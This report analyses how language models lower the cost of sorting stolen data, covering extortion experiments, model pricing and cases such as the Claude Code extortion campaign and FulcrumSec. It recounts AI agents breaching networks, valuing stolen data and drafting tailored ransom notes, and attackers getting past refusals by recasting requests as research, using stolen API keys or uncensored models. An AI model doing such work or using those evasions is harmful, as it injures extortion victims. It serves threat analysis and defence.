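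The scans came from the files on President Kennedy's assassination, which the US government released in March 2025. They run to 83,741 pages, some handwritten and some barely legible. A language model flagged 767 different Social Security numbers, and the team manually confirmed 708 of them, a precision of 92.3 per cent. The older method converts the images to text and then searches the text. Tesseract, a popular conversion program, transcribed 369 of the numbers correctly, but the data loss prevention tool recognised only 142 of those, often because the conversion had garbled the words "social security number" or moved them away from the digits. The language model found about five times as many numbers as the older method. It may have missed others because it refused to process 1,067 of the images, even though the team had given it a harmless-sounding reason for the task.

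### False alarms and the cost of checking

Precision was lowest in a search of web images. Carlini and colleagues took a million random pictures from LAION, a public collection of about five billion, and had an open-weight model look for sensitive ones. It flagged 210 as financially sensitive, but only 12 of them were, or about 6 per cent. Most of the rest were stock photos and similar pictures, such as mock credit cards.

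The model wrongly flagged only 198 of nearly a million pictures as financial documents, or about one in 5,000. But genuine financial documents were even rarer, at about one in 83,000, so the false alarms greatly outnumbered them. The same problem arises in any search for something rare, and a large stolen archive contains many rare things. A thief can't assume that a precision of 95 per cent for passwords will hold for evidence of bribery, which may appear in three files out of a million.

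Nearly all the cost of the image search came from running the model, not from checking for false alarms. The model looked at the million pictures for about one cent each, or $10,000 in total, which is more than $800 for every genuine find. At two minutes each, a person could check all 210 flagged pictures in seven hours, for $140 at $20 an hour.

Checking the flagged items can account for most of the cost of finding passwords. The team's figure of 40 cents excludes the cost of having a human filter out the false positives. If the counts of 300 and 600 refer to genuine passwords, Google's tool flagged about 430 items and the language model about 630. At two minutes and 67 cents per check, each genuine password costs about 96 cents with Google's tool and 84 cents with the model, even though the model costs more than 50 times as much to run. If each check takes less than about a minute, Google's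 tool is cheaper per password, though it finds half as many.

Carlini and colleagues argue that errors matter less to criminals than to honest users. If 10 per cent of attempts fail because the model's output was false, the criminals lose 10 per cent of the value. This is a reasonable assumption for passwords, since trying a wrong one usually does the thief little harm. It is less convincing for blackmail, where a thief has to check the model's claims before acting on them. A man accused of an affair he isn't having will not pay and may go to the police, and a company that receives a false claim about its own files learns that the gang has not understood them.

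The team expects models to take over the checking as well. In 2025, models could not do this for another task in the same paper, finding security flaws in 200 little-used browser extensions. The model reported 54 flaws, and the researchers had to test each one by hand to find the 19 that were real. Checking an inference about a person should be easier to automate, because a second model can reread the emails the first one relied on. But rereading will not reveal a mistake that both models make.

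### Old emails that the models may have seen before

Enron's employees wrote their emails around the turn of the century. Carlini and colleagues warn that people now send passwords by email far less often, so the number found in the Enron emails is a poor guide to a modern mailbox. They ask readers to focus on the difference between the methods instead. That is sensible, but the difference may have changed too. Employees now hold much of their conversation in chat programs, where messages are shorter and depend more on context. Pattern-matching tools would probably do worse on these messages, and language models might too.

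A more serious problem is that the models had probably seen some of the Enron emails in training, along with articles about the people in them. Researchers have used the emails for more than twenty years, and copies are all over the web. The paper does not test for this prior exposure. It may not matter much for passwords, because the model had to flag particular strings in the emails it was given. The finding about the affair is more doubtful, because a model that had already read about the trader's private life would have had less to infer.

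*Agent-Driven Corpus Linguistics* (2026) addresses the same difficulty in an AI system for studying large collections of text. The system logs every search and its result, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the model found a pattern in the texts or made it up from its training. A thief can take a similar precaution by demanding the exact emails behind each conclusion. This catches inventions, but it doesn't show whether the model would have found the affair in a mailbox it had never seen.

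The models also did well on the researcher's private phone pictures and on the Kennedy scans, which the government released only weeks before the paper came out, so memory cannot explain the results as a whole. But these experiments mostly tested reading and describing. The Enron experiment is the clearest example of an inference across many documents, but its result is also the most open to doubt. Repeating it on private mailboxes, with their owners' consent, would settle whether memory explains the result.

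### The same searches at 2026 prices

The paper's prices are now out of date, though small models did not become steadily cheaper. GPT-4o mini cost $0.15 per million tokens read, according to the price-comparison site Token Cost Calculator. Anthropic's small model of October 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5, cost $1. The large cuts came in 2026. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026), OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Luna in June at $1 per million tokens read and $6 per million written, then cut these prices to $0.20 and $1.20 on 30 July. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentioned pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI's announcement listed large-scale document analysis among the jobs that could now become economical to run widely.

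GPT-6 Luna followed in September at $0.10 and $0.50. Anthropic matched that price in October with Claude Haiku 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*). At this price, processing the archive of 700,000 short files described earlier would cost about $105 instead of $280.

The password search has not become much cheaper. If nearly all of the 2025 cost was for reading the emails, then $60 to $100 at GPT-4o mini's price bought roughly 500 million tokens, or 1,000 per email. GPT-6 Luna would read the same tokens for $50, compared with $75 for GPT-4o mini. Generating output can cost as much as reading the emails. Haiku 5.5 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Willison found that users cannot turn this off. If it wrote 200 tokens of reasoning for each email, that would add another $50.

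The cost of the search for relationships has changed much more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens read. In August 2025 Anthropic listed a price of $1.50 for batch jobs, which customers submit in bulk and collect later. If "several thousand" dollars means $4,000, the search used about 1.3 billion tokens at the $3 price. This is more than the password search needed because an email between two employees appears in both of their sets. The table shows what it would cost to read the same text with models on sale in October 2026. For the newer Claude models it adds 30 per cent to the number of tokens, because they count the same text as about 30 per cent more tokens, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Haiku 5.5*. The table leaves out the cost of the answers, which is small when each prompt contains dozens of emails.

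| Model | Price per million tokens read | Cost of the relationship search | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2025) | $3.00 | $4,000 | $27 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $130 | $0.90 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, short prompts | $0.10 | $170 | $1.20 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, long prompts | $0.50 | $870 | $5.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $3,500 | $23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $6,900 | $46 |
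| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $13,000 | $89 |

The prices for the larger Claude models come from Anthropic's *Pricing*, and the price for GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Both companies offer half-price batch processing, which a thief could use if they didn't need the results immediately.

A thief who wants one of the strongest models would pay more than Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2025. The large saving comes from using a small model, and it depends on whether a small model of 2026 can do what only Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do in 2025. That is likely, because Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* that its small model of October 2025 coded about as well as Claude Sonnet 4, which was a leading model five months earlier and is newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But coding is a different task from noticing an affair, so the estimate needs a test on real mail.

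If the small model is good enough, attackers have much less need to choose between deep and wide attacks. In the example with 10,000 victims, reading each person's mail at the 2025 cost of $27 would have raised the criminals' profit only from $200,000 to $230,000. At about $1 per person, the profit rises to about $490,000, before the cost of checking the model's reports. If a person spends ten minutes on each of the 10,000 reports at $20 an hour, checking costs about $33,000, more than three times as much as the reading.

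### Whether models can read that much at once

In the relationship search, the average employee's emails came to about nine million tokens. Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra accept about one million in a single prompt, and Haiku's price rises fivefold above 100,000. A thief therefore has to divide each mailbox into pieces, and the emails about the groceries may end up in a different piece from those about the breakfasts. The model can summarise each piece and then read the summaries together, but this works only if the summaries mention both women and the tone of the messages.

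Accuracy falls as more text is put into one prompt, though only slightly when the task is to find a string. The 2026 paper *SCOUT* says leading models are almost perfect at finding a planted sentence in a long text, and that this creates an illusion that the long-text problem is solved. It cites earlier tests in which accuracy dropped sharply beyond 100,000 tokens when the key information was only implied, and others in which models failed to combine evidence from different parts of a document.

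*CorpusQA* (2026) measured the effect with questions that require analysing a whole collection of documents. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-5 scored 82 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 80 per cent. At one million tokens, the best of the three models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 51 per cent. In July, *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Several did quite well on texts of 128,000 tokens or more, but every model's performance collapsed as the researchers made the questions harder. GPT-6 Astra and other recent models may well do better. These tests still support the distinction that the Enron experiments suggest, since models became reliable at finding strings well before they became reliable at combining scattered evidence.

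One way around the limit is to divide the work among many copies of a model. In *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), researchers trained a small open-weight model to split a long document among agents that each handle at most 8,000 tokens. They did not formally calculate the cost, but they expect it to be lower than the cost of giving GPT-5.4 the whole document, because the model is smaller and no agent processes a long text.

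Models also fail at many tasks when the mailbox is small. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) tested eight model configurations on an artificial mailbox of 65 messages with themes from the Enron collection. The researchers wrote new messages to avoid exposing private email, which also means that no model could have memorised them. The 206 office tasks included finding messages, filing them and arranging meetings. The best configuration, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 33.5 per cent of them, although 99.7 per cent of its commands ran without an error. It completed 36 per cent of the tasks that mainly involved reading messages. A command that runs without an error can still retrieve the wrong emails, and a thief who doesn't know the mailbox is unlikely to notice.

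This result probably understates how well the models can do a thief's work. Most of the tasks were an assistant's chores, and some called for tools that the models did not have. The models also did worst on the tasks labelled easiest, which suggests problems with the tasks or the grading. All eight configurations used models older than the strongest ones on sale when the paper appeared in September. Still, the result shows that a model can answer incorrectly even when the mailbox is short and the software works.

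Other researchers have tried to avoid having the model read every document. *GrepSeek* (2026) trained an agent to search 21 million documents, or 14 gigabytes of text, with ordinary computer commands, so that the model reads only what the commands return. *Follow the Entities* (2026) first builds a map of the collection, which it can do without a language model. Agents with the map scored 6.4 to 11.7 points higher than agents that searched the unmapped files, and read 34 to 57 per cent fewer tokens. The tests used complex questions whose answers were spread over several documents, much like questions a thief might ask about a company's files.

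These methods save the most when the thief has a specific question, such as which customers can cancel their contracts. They would help less with a secret like the trader's affair, which the model found because it had read all his mail and described everyone in it. A thief who doesn't know what he is looking for still has to pay to process the whole archive, though with a small model that may now cost about a dollar per mailbox.

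## The 2025 extortion campaign run with Claude Code

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who did to real victims much of what Carlini and colleagues tried on the Enron emails. According to the report, the criminal used Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models write and run programs, against at least 17 organisations in about a month. The victims included health care providers, emergency services, government bodies, religious institutions, a defence contractor and a financial institution. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, collected passwords and moved through the victims' networks. The criminal stole Social Security numbers, bank details, patient information and documents under US arms-export controls.

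The operator pressured victims only by threatening to publish their stolen data, and did not lock anyone's files. The operator therefore needed to know which of the stolen files would harm the victims if published.

### From stolen files to a demand

Claude Code extracted thousands of individuals' records from the files, including addresses, financial details and medical records, and organised them for the operator to make money from. It also read the victims' financial documents to work out how much to demand. Anthropic published simulated examples of the documents Claude Code wrote.

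One of them is a "profit plan" for an organisation funded partly by donations. It lists the organisation's budget, cash, investments and salaries, then its donors with their giving histories and contact details. It then gives the operator four ways to make money: demanding payment from the organisation, selling the data to other criminals, blackmailing the largest donors individually, or trying the organisation first and the other two options if that fails. It also includes a price for the data and an estimate of the chance that the organisation will pay.

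Claude Code then wrote a ransom note for each victim, with exact financial figures, the number of employees and threats based on the rules of the victim's industry. In the simulated note to a defence contractor, the operator threatens to report the loss of export-controlled documents to the agencies that enforce those controls, and presents the demand as a fraction of what the contractor would otherwise lose. Victims had 48 to 72 hours before the ransom went up. Anthropic puts the demands at $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin in one passage, but says in another that they occasionally exceeded $500,000.

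Notes this specific are the kind of demand that Clop never seems to have tried on a large scale.

A balance sheet shows how much cash an organisation holds, so a model that reads it correctly can roughly estimate how much the victim could pay. Stolen files are a much less reliable guide to whether the victim will pay. Anthropic does not explain how the model estimated the chance of payment, and its estimate may have been little more than a guess.

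### Whether anyone paid

Anthropic did not say whether any victim paid, how many of the 17 received a demand, or whether the figures in the notes were correct. It may not know, since any replies from victims would have gone through email accounts outside its service.

Coveware estimated payment rates of 2.5 per cent for Clop's MOVEit campaign and 20 per cent for its GoAnywhere campaign. If all 17 organisations received a demand and each had a 2.5 per cent chance of paying, the probability that nobody paid would be 0.975<sup>17</sup>, or about 65 per cent. With a 20 per cent chance, it would be about 2 per cent. This case can't show whether notes that quote a victim's own accounts move the payment rate from 2.5 per cent towards 20 per cent.

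Even the low payment rate of 2.5 per cent might satisfy someone working alone, who wouldn't have to divide the income among a gang. At that rate, the expected income from 17 victims is about $212,000 for a month's work if each payment is $500,000, and about $32,000 if each is $75,000.

### One person instead of a team

Extorting a defence contractor, a hospital and a church in the same month used to take several kinds of knowledge. A gang needed people who could break into the networks, read the files in the victim's language and understand the accounts. It also needed someone who knew which rules applied to each victim, in order to threaten the contractor with export penalties and the hospital with privacy law. The operator of this campaign seems to have worked in Russian, since the simulated instructions ask the model to communicate in Russian, but the simulated notes to the victims are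 in English.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that such an attack might otherwise have needed "a team of sophisticated actors", OODA Loop reported. He is probably right about the amount of work. The quality is harder to judge, because Anthropic did not compare the ransom notes with an experienced gang's, and a threat that sounds expert to the attacker may not impress the victim's lawyers.

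Working alone also spares the operator the cost and risk of recruits, at least for the reading and the writing.

### Two hackers who struggled to get paid

Two cases from 2026 show how far a lone hacker can get with AI and still have trouble making money.

Over several weeks from 26 December 2025, one person broke into nine Mexican government organisations, according to an investigation by the security firm Gambit that Uren (2026) recounts in *It Is Time to Ban the Sale of Precise Geolocation*. SC Media's *Mexico reportedly breached via Claude exploitation* reported that 150 gigabytes of data were stolen, including voter lists, civil registry files and nearly 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the taxpayer count must include companies, duplicates or dead people. The tax authority and the electoral institute dismissed the reported breach.

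Claude Code generated and ran about 75 per cent of the hacker's commands on the victims' machines. The hacker used an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, for analysis. A 17,550-line program collected data from 305 of the tax authority's servers and passed it to the model, which wrote 2,957 reports on what each server was for, how important it was and where the hacker could go next. This analysis helped with the break-in but did not find anyone who would pay for the records. The hacker also built a service for forging tax certificates, which would still have needed customers.

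The other hacker was probably a young man in Addis Ababa. He ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on a server he had broken into. The server's owner copied his working directory and gave it to malware researchers. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* draws on more than 1,000 recorded sessions, which show that he broke into at least 14 companies. His instructions were often as vague as "recon this", according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*. After each success, Claude wrote a report estimating the stolen data's value in dollars, and at his request it ranked the companies by projected ransom in a document titled "Goldmine". He also obtained a list of ways to cash in, including extortion, selling the data and stealing funds directly. Nothing in the logs confirms that he earned anything.

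Much like the 2025 operator, he had the valuation and the plan, but he apparently made no money from them. Uren (2026), in *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations*, groups him with the Mexican hacker as people who broke in very successfully but struggled to make money from their access. He contrasts them with established extortion groups such as FulcrumSec, which use AI to pressure victims and sometimes get paid.

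An extortionist who gets the idea from a model still has to reach someone with the authority to pay, persuade them that the data will stay private afterwards, and collect the money without getting caught. The second task is especially hard for newcomers because, unlike established gangs, they have no record of how they treated people who paid for a victim to look up. Uren's article also covers JADEPUFFER, a ransomware operation run entirely by a language model. It locked the victims' files without keeping the keys, so paying could not have recovered them. Its ransom note listed a sample address from Bitcoin's documentation as the place to send the money.

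However, these cases probably exaggerate how badly lone hackers do. Researchers could study the two men's methods only because they got hold of servers the hackers had used, and the Ethiopian had asked Claude to edit a résumé with his full name on it. People that careless are likely to be worse than average at collecting ransoms too. The Ethiopian may also have sold something without mentioning it to the model. Researchers at Cisco Talos examined prompt logs left behind by many actors and found that a user's existing skill largely determined how much AI added. That fits the contrast with established groups, though the researchers didn't measure negotiating skill.

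*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, takes a similar view of the economics. AI makes marginal targets worth attacking because it lowers the skill and labour an attack needs, while the possible payoff stays largely unchanged. People still choose the targets and handle monetisation. This is the reading rule from the start of the report applied to whole victims, since *c* has fallen and *v* has not risen.

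### When the thief does not need to be paid

The same collection of cases includes two in which analysis was nearly all the thief needed.

In the spring of 2026 a French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist then built a search engine and loaded it with newly stolen material and tens of millions of rows from earlier leaks, including national health identifiers and data from justice systems. The software put phone and identity numbers into a standard form so that records from different leaks would match. This shared key made it an easy case of the mosaic effect. Anyone who visited the site on the dark web could look up people connected with a particular political movement by name, so the harm to those people did not depend on a ransom or a buyer.

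In the other case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system. Within several days it had worked out the system's architecture, parts and suppliers, and the details of an unannounced product. The group used AI throughout its operations, including to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Nobody outside the group knows how long its engineers would have taken without AI. Carlini and colleagues expected states to gain little from the models of 2025, but this group evidently found those of 2026 worth using.

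Better analysis led almost directly to the results the activist and the spies wanted, but it only improved the extortionist's letter, which the victim could still ignore.

### What the provider could see

Anthropic could describe the 2025 campaign in such detail because the operator used its service. Unlike the victims of an ordinary theft, who never learn how the thief valued their files, Anthropic's staff had access to the operator's instructions, the summaries of the stolen data and the drafts of the ransom notes.

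Anthropic banned the accounts, shared technical indicators with partners and began developing a classifier, a program that flags such activity automatically. But 17 organisations had already been hit, and banning the accounts could not recover their data. Anthropic also indicates that its investigators found the case through ad hoc threat hunting, meaning that they were looking for misuse rather than responding to a routine alarm. About a month later, in mid-September, Anthropic detected suspicious activity that turned out to be a Chinese state-sponsored campaign. The attackers targeted about thirty organisations and got into a few of them.

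Outsiders exposed the two lone hackers of 2026. In the Mexican case, Schneier reports in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* that Anthropic investigated after receiving Gambit's findings, then disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. The hacker had split the work between two companies, so Anthropic's records covered many of the commands and OpenAI's the server reports.

The two companies' safeguards flagged only ten policy violations in the Ethiopian's sessions, and nine of those flags came from Claude. Most came when he asked how to make money from the data. That makes sense because companies hire security testers to break into their networks, so an intrusion alone doesn't prove a crime, but a tester has no obvious need to know how much the client's data would sell for. He usually got around the refusals by rewording the request as research.

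Sorting, the part of the work that AI has made cheapest, also looks the most innocent to a provider, so it is likely to be harder to detect than pricing. A request to find every Social Security number in a folder, or to list the contracts that mention a penalty, could come from a thief, but also from a law firm, a company checking what it has lost or a researcher like Gautam.

Attackers may also use somebody else's account. The Ethiopian used a Claude installation copied from a software developer, who was using it at the same time. The French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that give a customer's programs access to a model and identify the customer to bill. The activist's software rotated among the keys to blend in with the real owners' traffic. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, the group that later claimed to have hacked Clop, used one victim's key for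 about three weeks to attack other organisations. Banning such an account also cuts off the legitimate customer, and the thief can switch to another stolen key.

Thieves can also avoid the large providers by running an open-weight model on their own machines. Cisco Talos watched one actor switch from a model that refused a request to an uncensored version, which completed the task.

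## FulcrumSec and the use of AI in ransom negotiations

Established extortion groups already know how to collect a ransom, so they can use AI to make the threat more convincing. The best-documented example is FulcrumSec, which has been active since about September 2025 but did not claim victims regularly until late April 2026, according to GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026). The group steals data and threatens to publish it, and GuidePoint has found no sign that it locks victims' files. GuidePoint counted 21 claimed victims, and Uren reported that the group was claiming 25 by mid-July.

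FulcrumSec breaks in without needing AI, by looking for passwords and access keys that companies have left in the public code of their websites or in readable logs. It uses them to enter the company's cloud storage, then searches there for more keys. It prefers to copy whole databases, and sometimes joins them together. GuidePoint thinks the group relies heavily on language models to read the copied data and pick out the most sensitive findings. Arete, another company that responds to break-ins, has also observed FulcrumSec and two other groups, INC Ransom and Settra, using AI to analyse stolen data.

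### One number that joins every table

GuidePoint's main example is a negotiation with an unnamed company. FulcrumSec had copied the databases the company's business ran on, and the victim had apparently asked how the thieves could tell which records belonged to the same person. GuidePoint published a re-creation of the group's reply, with placeholders for the database field names and most of the figures. The stolen data included loan histories, incomes and credit scores, so the victim was probably a lender.

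A large database keeps different facts in different tables. Its designers give each customer a number and repeat it in every table to show which rows concern the same customer. The rows below come from four tables of an imaginary lender.

| Table | Customer number | Contents of the row |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 48213 | Ana Ruiz, born 3 May 1984, 12 Mill Lane |
| Bank accounts | 48213 | Account 5520 7702 |
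| Driver's licences | 48213 | Licence R551-0934 |
| Loan notes | 48213 | Asked to delay payments after her husband's death |

A thief who has only the second row can't tell whose account number it is, and the loan note alone describes the hardship of someone the thief can't identify. Searching for every row with the number 48213 returns all four, and the same search can be run for a million customers at once.

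In the re-created reply, the group describes this structure on a much larger scale. Each row of the first table contained a name, birth date, home address and the key. The same key appeared in dozens of other tables, which held bank accounts, licences, phone numbers and employers. For hundreds of thousands of customers, the database also contained verbatim notes about the hardest times in their lives.

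This is the easy kind of mosaic effect. The group told the victim that the victim's own analysts needed the key shared by the tables to do their work, as analysts at almost any company do. A company can still make the thief's job harder by keeping the tables in separate systems, so that one stolen password does not open all of them.

Finding the key is the slow part for an outsider. A working database can have hundreds of tables with cryptic names, some of them out of date, and a thief has to discover which column holds the customer number and which tables are worth joining. A model can help because it needs to read only the table and column names, which are much smaller than the data. For 500 tables with 30 columns each, at ten tokens per column name, the list comes to 150,000 tokens. Reading it with the large model priced earlier, at $5 per million tokens, would cost 75 cents. The thief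 can then test the suggested joins on a few customers by checking whether the names and birth dates agree.

### Why hashing did not hide the numbers

Some of the company's tables contained another identifier in hashed form, apparently a number that each customer already had. A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length string. The same input always gives the same string, and nobody is supposed to be able to work backwards from the string to the input. A company that stores only the hashes can check whether two records have the same number without keeping the number itself.

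A thief can work forwards instead, by hashing every possible number until one of the results matches. GuidePoint blanked out what the identifier was and how many digits it had, but a US Social Security number is a reasonable example. It has nine digits, so there are at most 10<sup>9</sup>, or one billion, possible numbers. Suppose a computer calculates ten million hashes a second, a modest speed for SHA-256, the function this company used. The time it needs to hash every possible number is

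1,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 100 seconds.

The thief saves each hash next to its number, in a file of about 36 gigabytes, and can then look up any stolen hash, so hashing hardly protects a nine-digit number at all. It protects a long random password well. A random password of 12 characters has about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> possibilities, and the same computer would need about 1.5 billion years to try them all.

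The group added that it would not have tried if the company had used a function designed to resist this attack. Such functions are deliberately slow. If each hash took a tenth of a second, a billion of them would keep one processor busy for a little over three years. The company could also have mixed a different random value into each customer's hash, which would have forced the thief to start again for every customer. According to the group, the company had protected its users' passwords properly, so its engineers knew how to do it.

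In other tables, the company had only shifted each character by a fixed number of places, so that 1 became 9 and 2 became a colon. A one-line program can reverse this shift. For many customers, the thieves may not have needed to reverse the hashes, because they had found the same identifiers in plain text in another table, next to the key that linked them to the rest of the data.

### How GuidePoint inferred the use of a model

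GuidePoint infers that the group used a language model for this analysis, but nobody outside the group saw this happen, and GuidePoint does not know which model it was. GuidePoint argues that the analysis was more complex than the group's known abilities would explain, that the wording was unusually precise, and that the negotiation was too short for a person to make sense of such a complicated database. It accepts that someone who already knew the database from the inside, or who had a long time to work undisturbed, could have done the same.

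The argument from time would be the strongest, but GuidePoint did not say how long FulcrumSec had held the data. The group claims to have spent more than two months inside the systems of another victim, the drug company Novo Nordisk. If it held the data in this case for that long, it could have studied the tables before sending its first message.

The language of the messages is weaker evidence of AI use. GuidePoint compares them with messages from groups whose members are not native English speakers, but it also notes that FulcrumSec sometimes uses British spelling and suggests that the group may include English speakers. Readers cannot judge the wording from a re-creation of the messages. The method of reversing the hashes is also well known, so a competent programmer would not need AI for it.

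The general claim that FulcrumSec uses models on stolen data has better evidence. Arete has also observed it, and FulcrumSec has described doing so in two other cases.

### Novo Nordisk

One of these cases is the theft from Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic and Wegovy. *FulcrumSec Leaks Novo Nordisk Data After $25M Demand Goes Unpaid*, published by the data-theft blog DataBreaches.net, gives the group's account. The group said it got in during March 2026 after finding an access code for the company's software repositories in the code of an obscure web page. It said it then copied the repositories, searched them for more passwords and used those to reach other systems. It claimed to have finished copying long before the company changed any passwords.

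Insurance Journal reported that the group shared its correspondence with the company, which began on 1 June. It included a list of the 700,717 stolen files, which totaled 1.3 terabytes. Arghire's *Cybercrime Group Claims Novo Nordisk Hack* reports that the messages also contained some of the company's passwords as proof of the theft. The group demanded $25 million.

On 11 June the company announced the break-in and, according to FulcrumSec, stopped replying. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported that the group accused the company of stalling while it prepared the announcement. The group then offered not to publish certain personal data if the company at least gave it a final answer. The company allegedly replied that it would not pay, and on 16 June the group published 264 gigabytes of data.

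Much of the information here comes from the thieves. Novo Nordisk's account comes mainly from a press release (Novo Nordisk, 2026) and its *Incident update* web page for trial participants. Information Age also described the company's warning to health professionals. The table compares the two accounts.

| Subject | What the company confirmed | What the group claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | Access to "a limited number" of internal systems | More than two months in several cloud systems |
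| Amount copied | Some non-public data, with no figure | 1.3 terabytes in 700,717 files |
| Trial participants | Coded health data without names | Coded records on about 11,500 people |
| Health professionals | Contact details and registration numbers may have been exposed | Data on 46,843 Danish physicians, among others |
| Drug research | Not mentioned | Five undisclosed drug programmes, drug recipes and source code |
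| AI models | Not mentioned | 33 trained models and 75 datasets |
| Ransom | Not mentioned | $25 million, refused |

The accounts agree that the thieves copied coded patient data, though how serious that is depends on whether anyone can re-identify the patients. The company has neither confirmed nor denied the theft of research data and AI models. It has good reasons to say little during an investigation, so its silence is not evidence either way. Reuters could not immediately verify the published files. Thomas Willkan of the security firm Lab-1, who follows the group closely, told Reuters that the group's claims were "usually quite legit". But the group's statement that the company had negotiated with it for several weeks before 11 June fits poorly with the correspondence it shared, which started only ten days before that date.

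Another hacker demanded $50 million from Novo Nordisk over a smaller theft. FulcrumSec said it had nothing to do with that incident, which Novo Nordisk had not confirmed when HIPAA Journal (2026) reported on it.

### What the AI agents could not judge

FulcrumSec told DataBreaches.net that it had used a team of AI agents to analyse the company's private AI models. Uren reported that FulcrumSec believed the stolen data could save a competitor three to five years of development. If that were true, $25 million would be a low price.

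The group was less confident in its public message a few days later. According to Information Age, it admitted that "99% of what these models are capable of is over our heads" and said it would need time to consult enough experts. So the agents had produced an estimate of the models' value that their operators could not check. The agents may have correctly described what each model was for, since developers usually store that information with a model. But the number of years a competitor would save also depends on how far the competitor has already got, which Novo Nordisk's files would not show. Estimating that number is what Heuer called a conceptual task, and the agents seem to have given a confident figure with little evidence for it.

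The number of files is almost the same as in the 700,000-file archive used earlier to compare reading costs, but the contents are very different. The AI models and their datasets made up 1.06 of the 1.3 terabytes, or about 82 per cent. The earlier calculation assumed short pieces of text, so it is a poor guide to the cost of analysing this material. A competitor could also run the models without reading anything, so their value to a thief need not depend on that cost.

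FulcrumSec first published only three of the models, as samples. It later released what it described as 30 models and 70 datasets, according to Paubox's *Fulcrumsec leaks Novo Nordisk's alleged AI and ML ecosystem*. About half a terabyte of this was microscope images of cells. The three models missing from the original 33 may be the samples already published.

### Reports for researchers and reporters

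The group had started producing analysis for outsiders in October 2025, after it stole data from Avnet, an American distributor of electronic components. It sent a report on the theft to vx-underground, which collects malware and malware research. According to Uren, the report included a complete file listing, an explanation of what the files contained, pictures of some of them, the group's motives and the thinking behind its logo. Vx-underground remarked that the group had done all the research and writing for it.

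FulcrumSec claimed it produced this report with OpenAI access keys it had stolen from Avnet, so Avnet would have paid for the analysis of its own data. The group also used the keys to write programs for listing and copying files, according to BornCity's *Electronics distributor Avnet confirms data leak (Sept. 2025)* (2025).

ThaiCERT's *Avnet Confirms Data Breach from External Cloud, Says Stolen Data Is Unreadable* (2025) reports that Avnet confirmed the breach but said nobody could read the data without its proprietary tools. BornCity, a German technology blog, looked at some of the samples and found plain text files of customer data, including identifiable European customers. The group said most of the data was in Parquet files, an open format that free software can read. The samples show that Avnet's assurance was too broad, though a few samples cannot establish that all of the data was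 readable.

In August 2026 the group stole customer data from Manchester Airports Group (MAG), which runs Manchester, Stansted and East Midlands airports. MAG said the theft affected about 8.7 million customers and that in the vast majority of cases the thieves obtained only an email address (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on Manchester Airports Group exposes data of 8.7 million customers*). The system held no bank or card details.

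FulcrumSec's description was much more alarming. *FulcrumSec Claims Responsibility for Manchester Airport Group Breach* (Muncaster, 2026) reports the group's inventory of the data it published, which was about 549 gigabytes uncompressed. The inventory listed nearly 2.5 million purchases, 108,000 vehicle registrations and more than 461,000 text messages that gave a passenger's booking date, car park and vehicle. The group also claimed to have nearly 191,000 bookings for future travel, which burglars could use to learn when a house would be empty. It added that some of these travellers were probably politicians or military staff, judging by their email addresses.

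The future bookings amount to about 2 per cent of the number of customers affected, but they are much more newsworthy than 8.7 million email addresses. The group would not have needed AI to find them, since an ordinary database query can select bookings by date and email addresses by their endings. None of these reports attributes the inventory to a model. A model might have suggested the burglary angle, but a person could easily have thought of it too.

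Outsiders have confirmed part of the inventory. *Manchester Airports Group Data Breach*, a page on Have I Been Pwned, a site where people can check whether their details have leaked, records 8.7 million affected addresses along with names, purchases and vehicle registrations. CircleID's *FulcrumSec Claims 86 GB Data Theft in Manchester Airports Breach* reports that the news site BleepingComputer matched one record to a traveller's real purchase history but could not verify the claim about future travel. MAG declined to address that claim. FulcrumSec said MAG had refused to pay. It also said it had removed the most sensitive parts of the data before publishing the rest. If those parts included the future bookings, outsiders cannot use the published data to count them.

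### How analysis changes the bargaining

A victim that cares only about money should pay a ransom *R* if

*R* < *q* × *L*,

where *L* is the loss that publication would cause and *q* is how much paying reduces the chance of publication. Suppose publication would cost a company $40 million, and paying would lower its chance from 90 to 40 per cent. Then *q* is 0.5, and the company should pay at most $20 million. In practice the company knows neither number when the demand arrives, so the two sides are partly bargaining over what the company believes.

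According to GuidePoint, most groups use business databases such as Crunchbase and ZoomInfo to set their ransom demands. These databases give a rough idea of what a company can afford but no information about *L*. The financial accounts used by the operator of the 2025 Claude Code campaign had much the same limitation. FulcrumSec instead based its demand on the contents of the stolen data. GuidePoint thinks this gave the group a firm position and little reason to lower its price.

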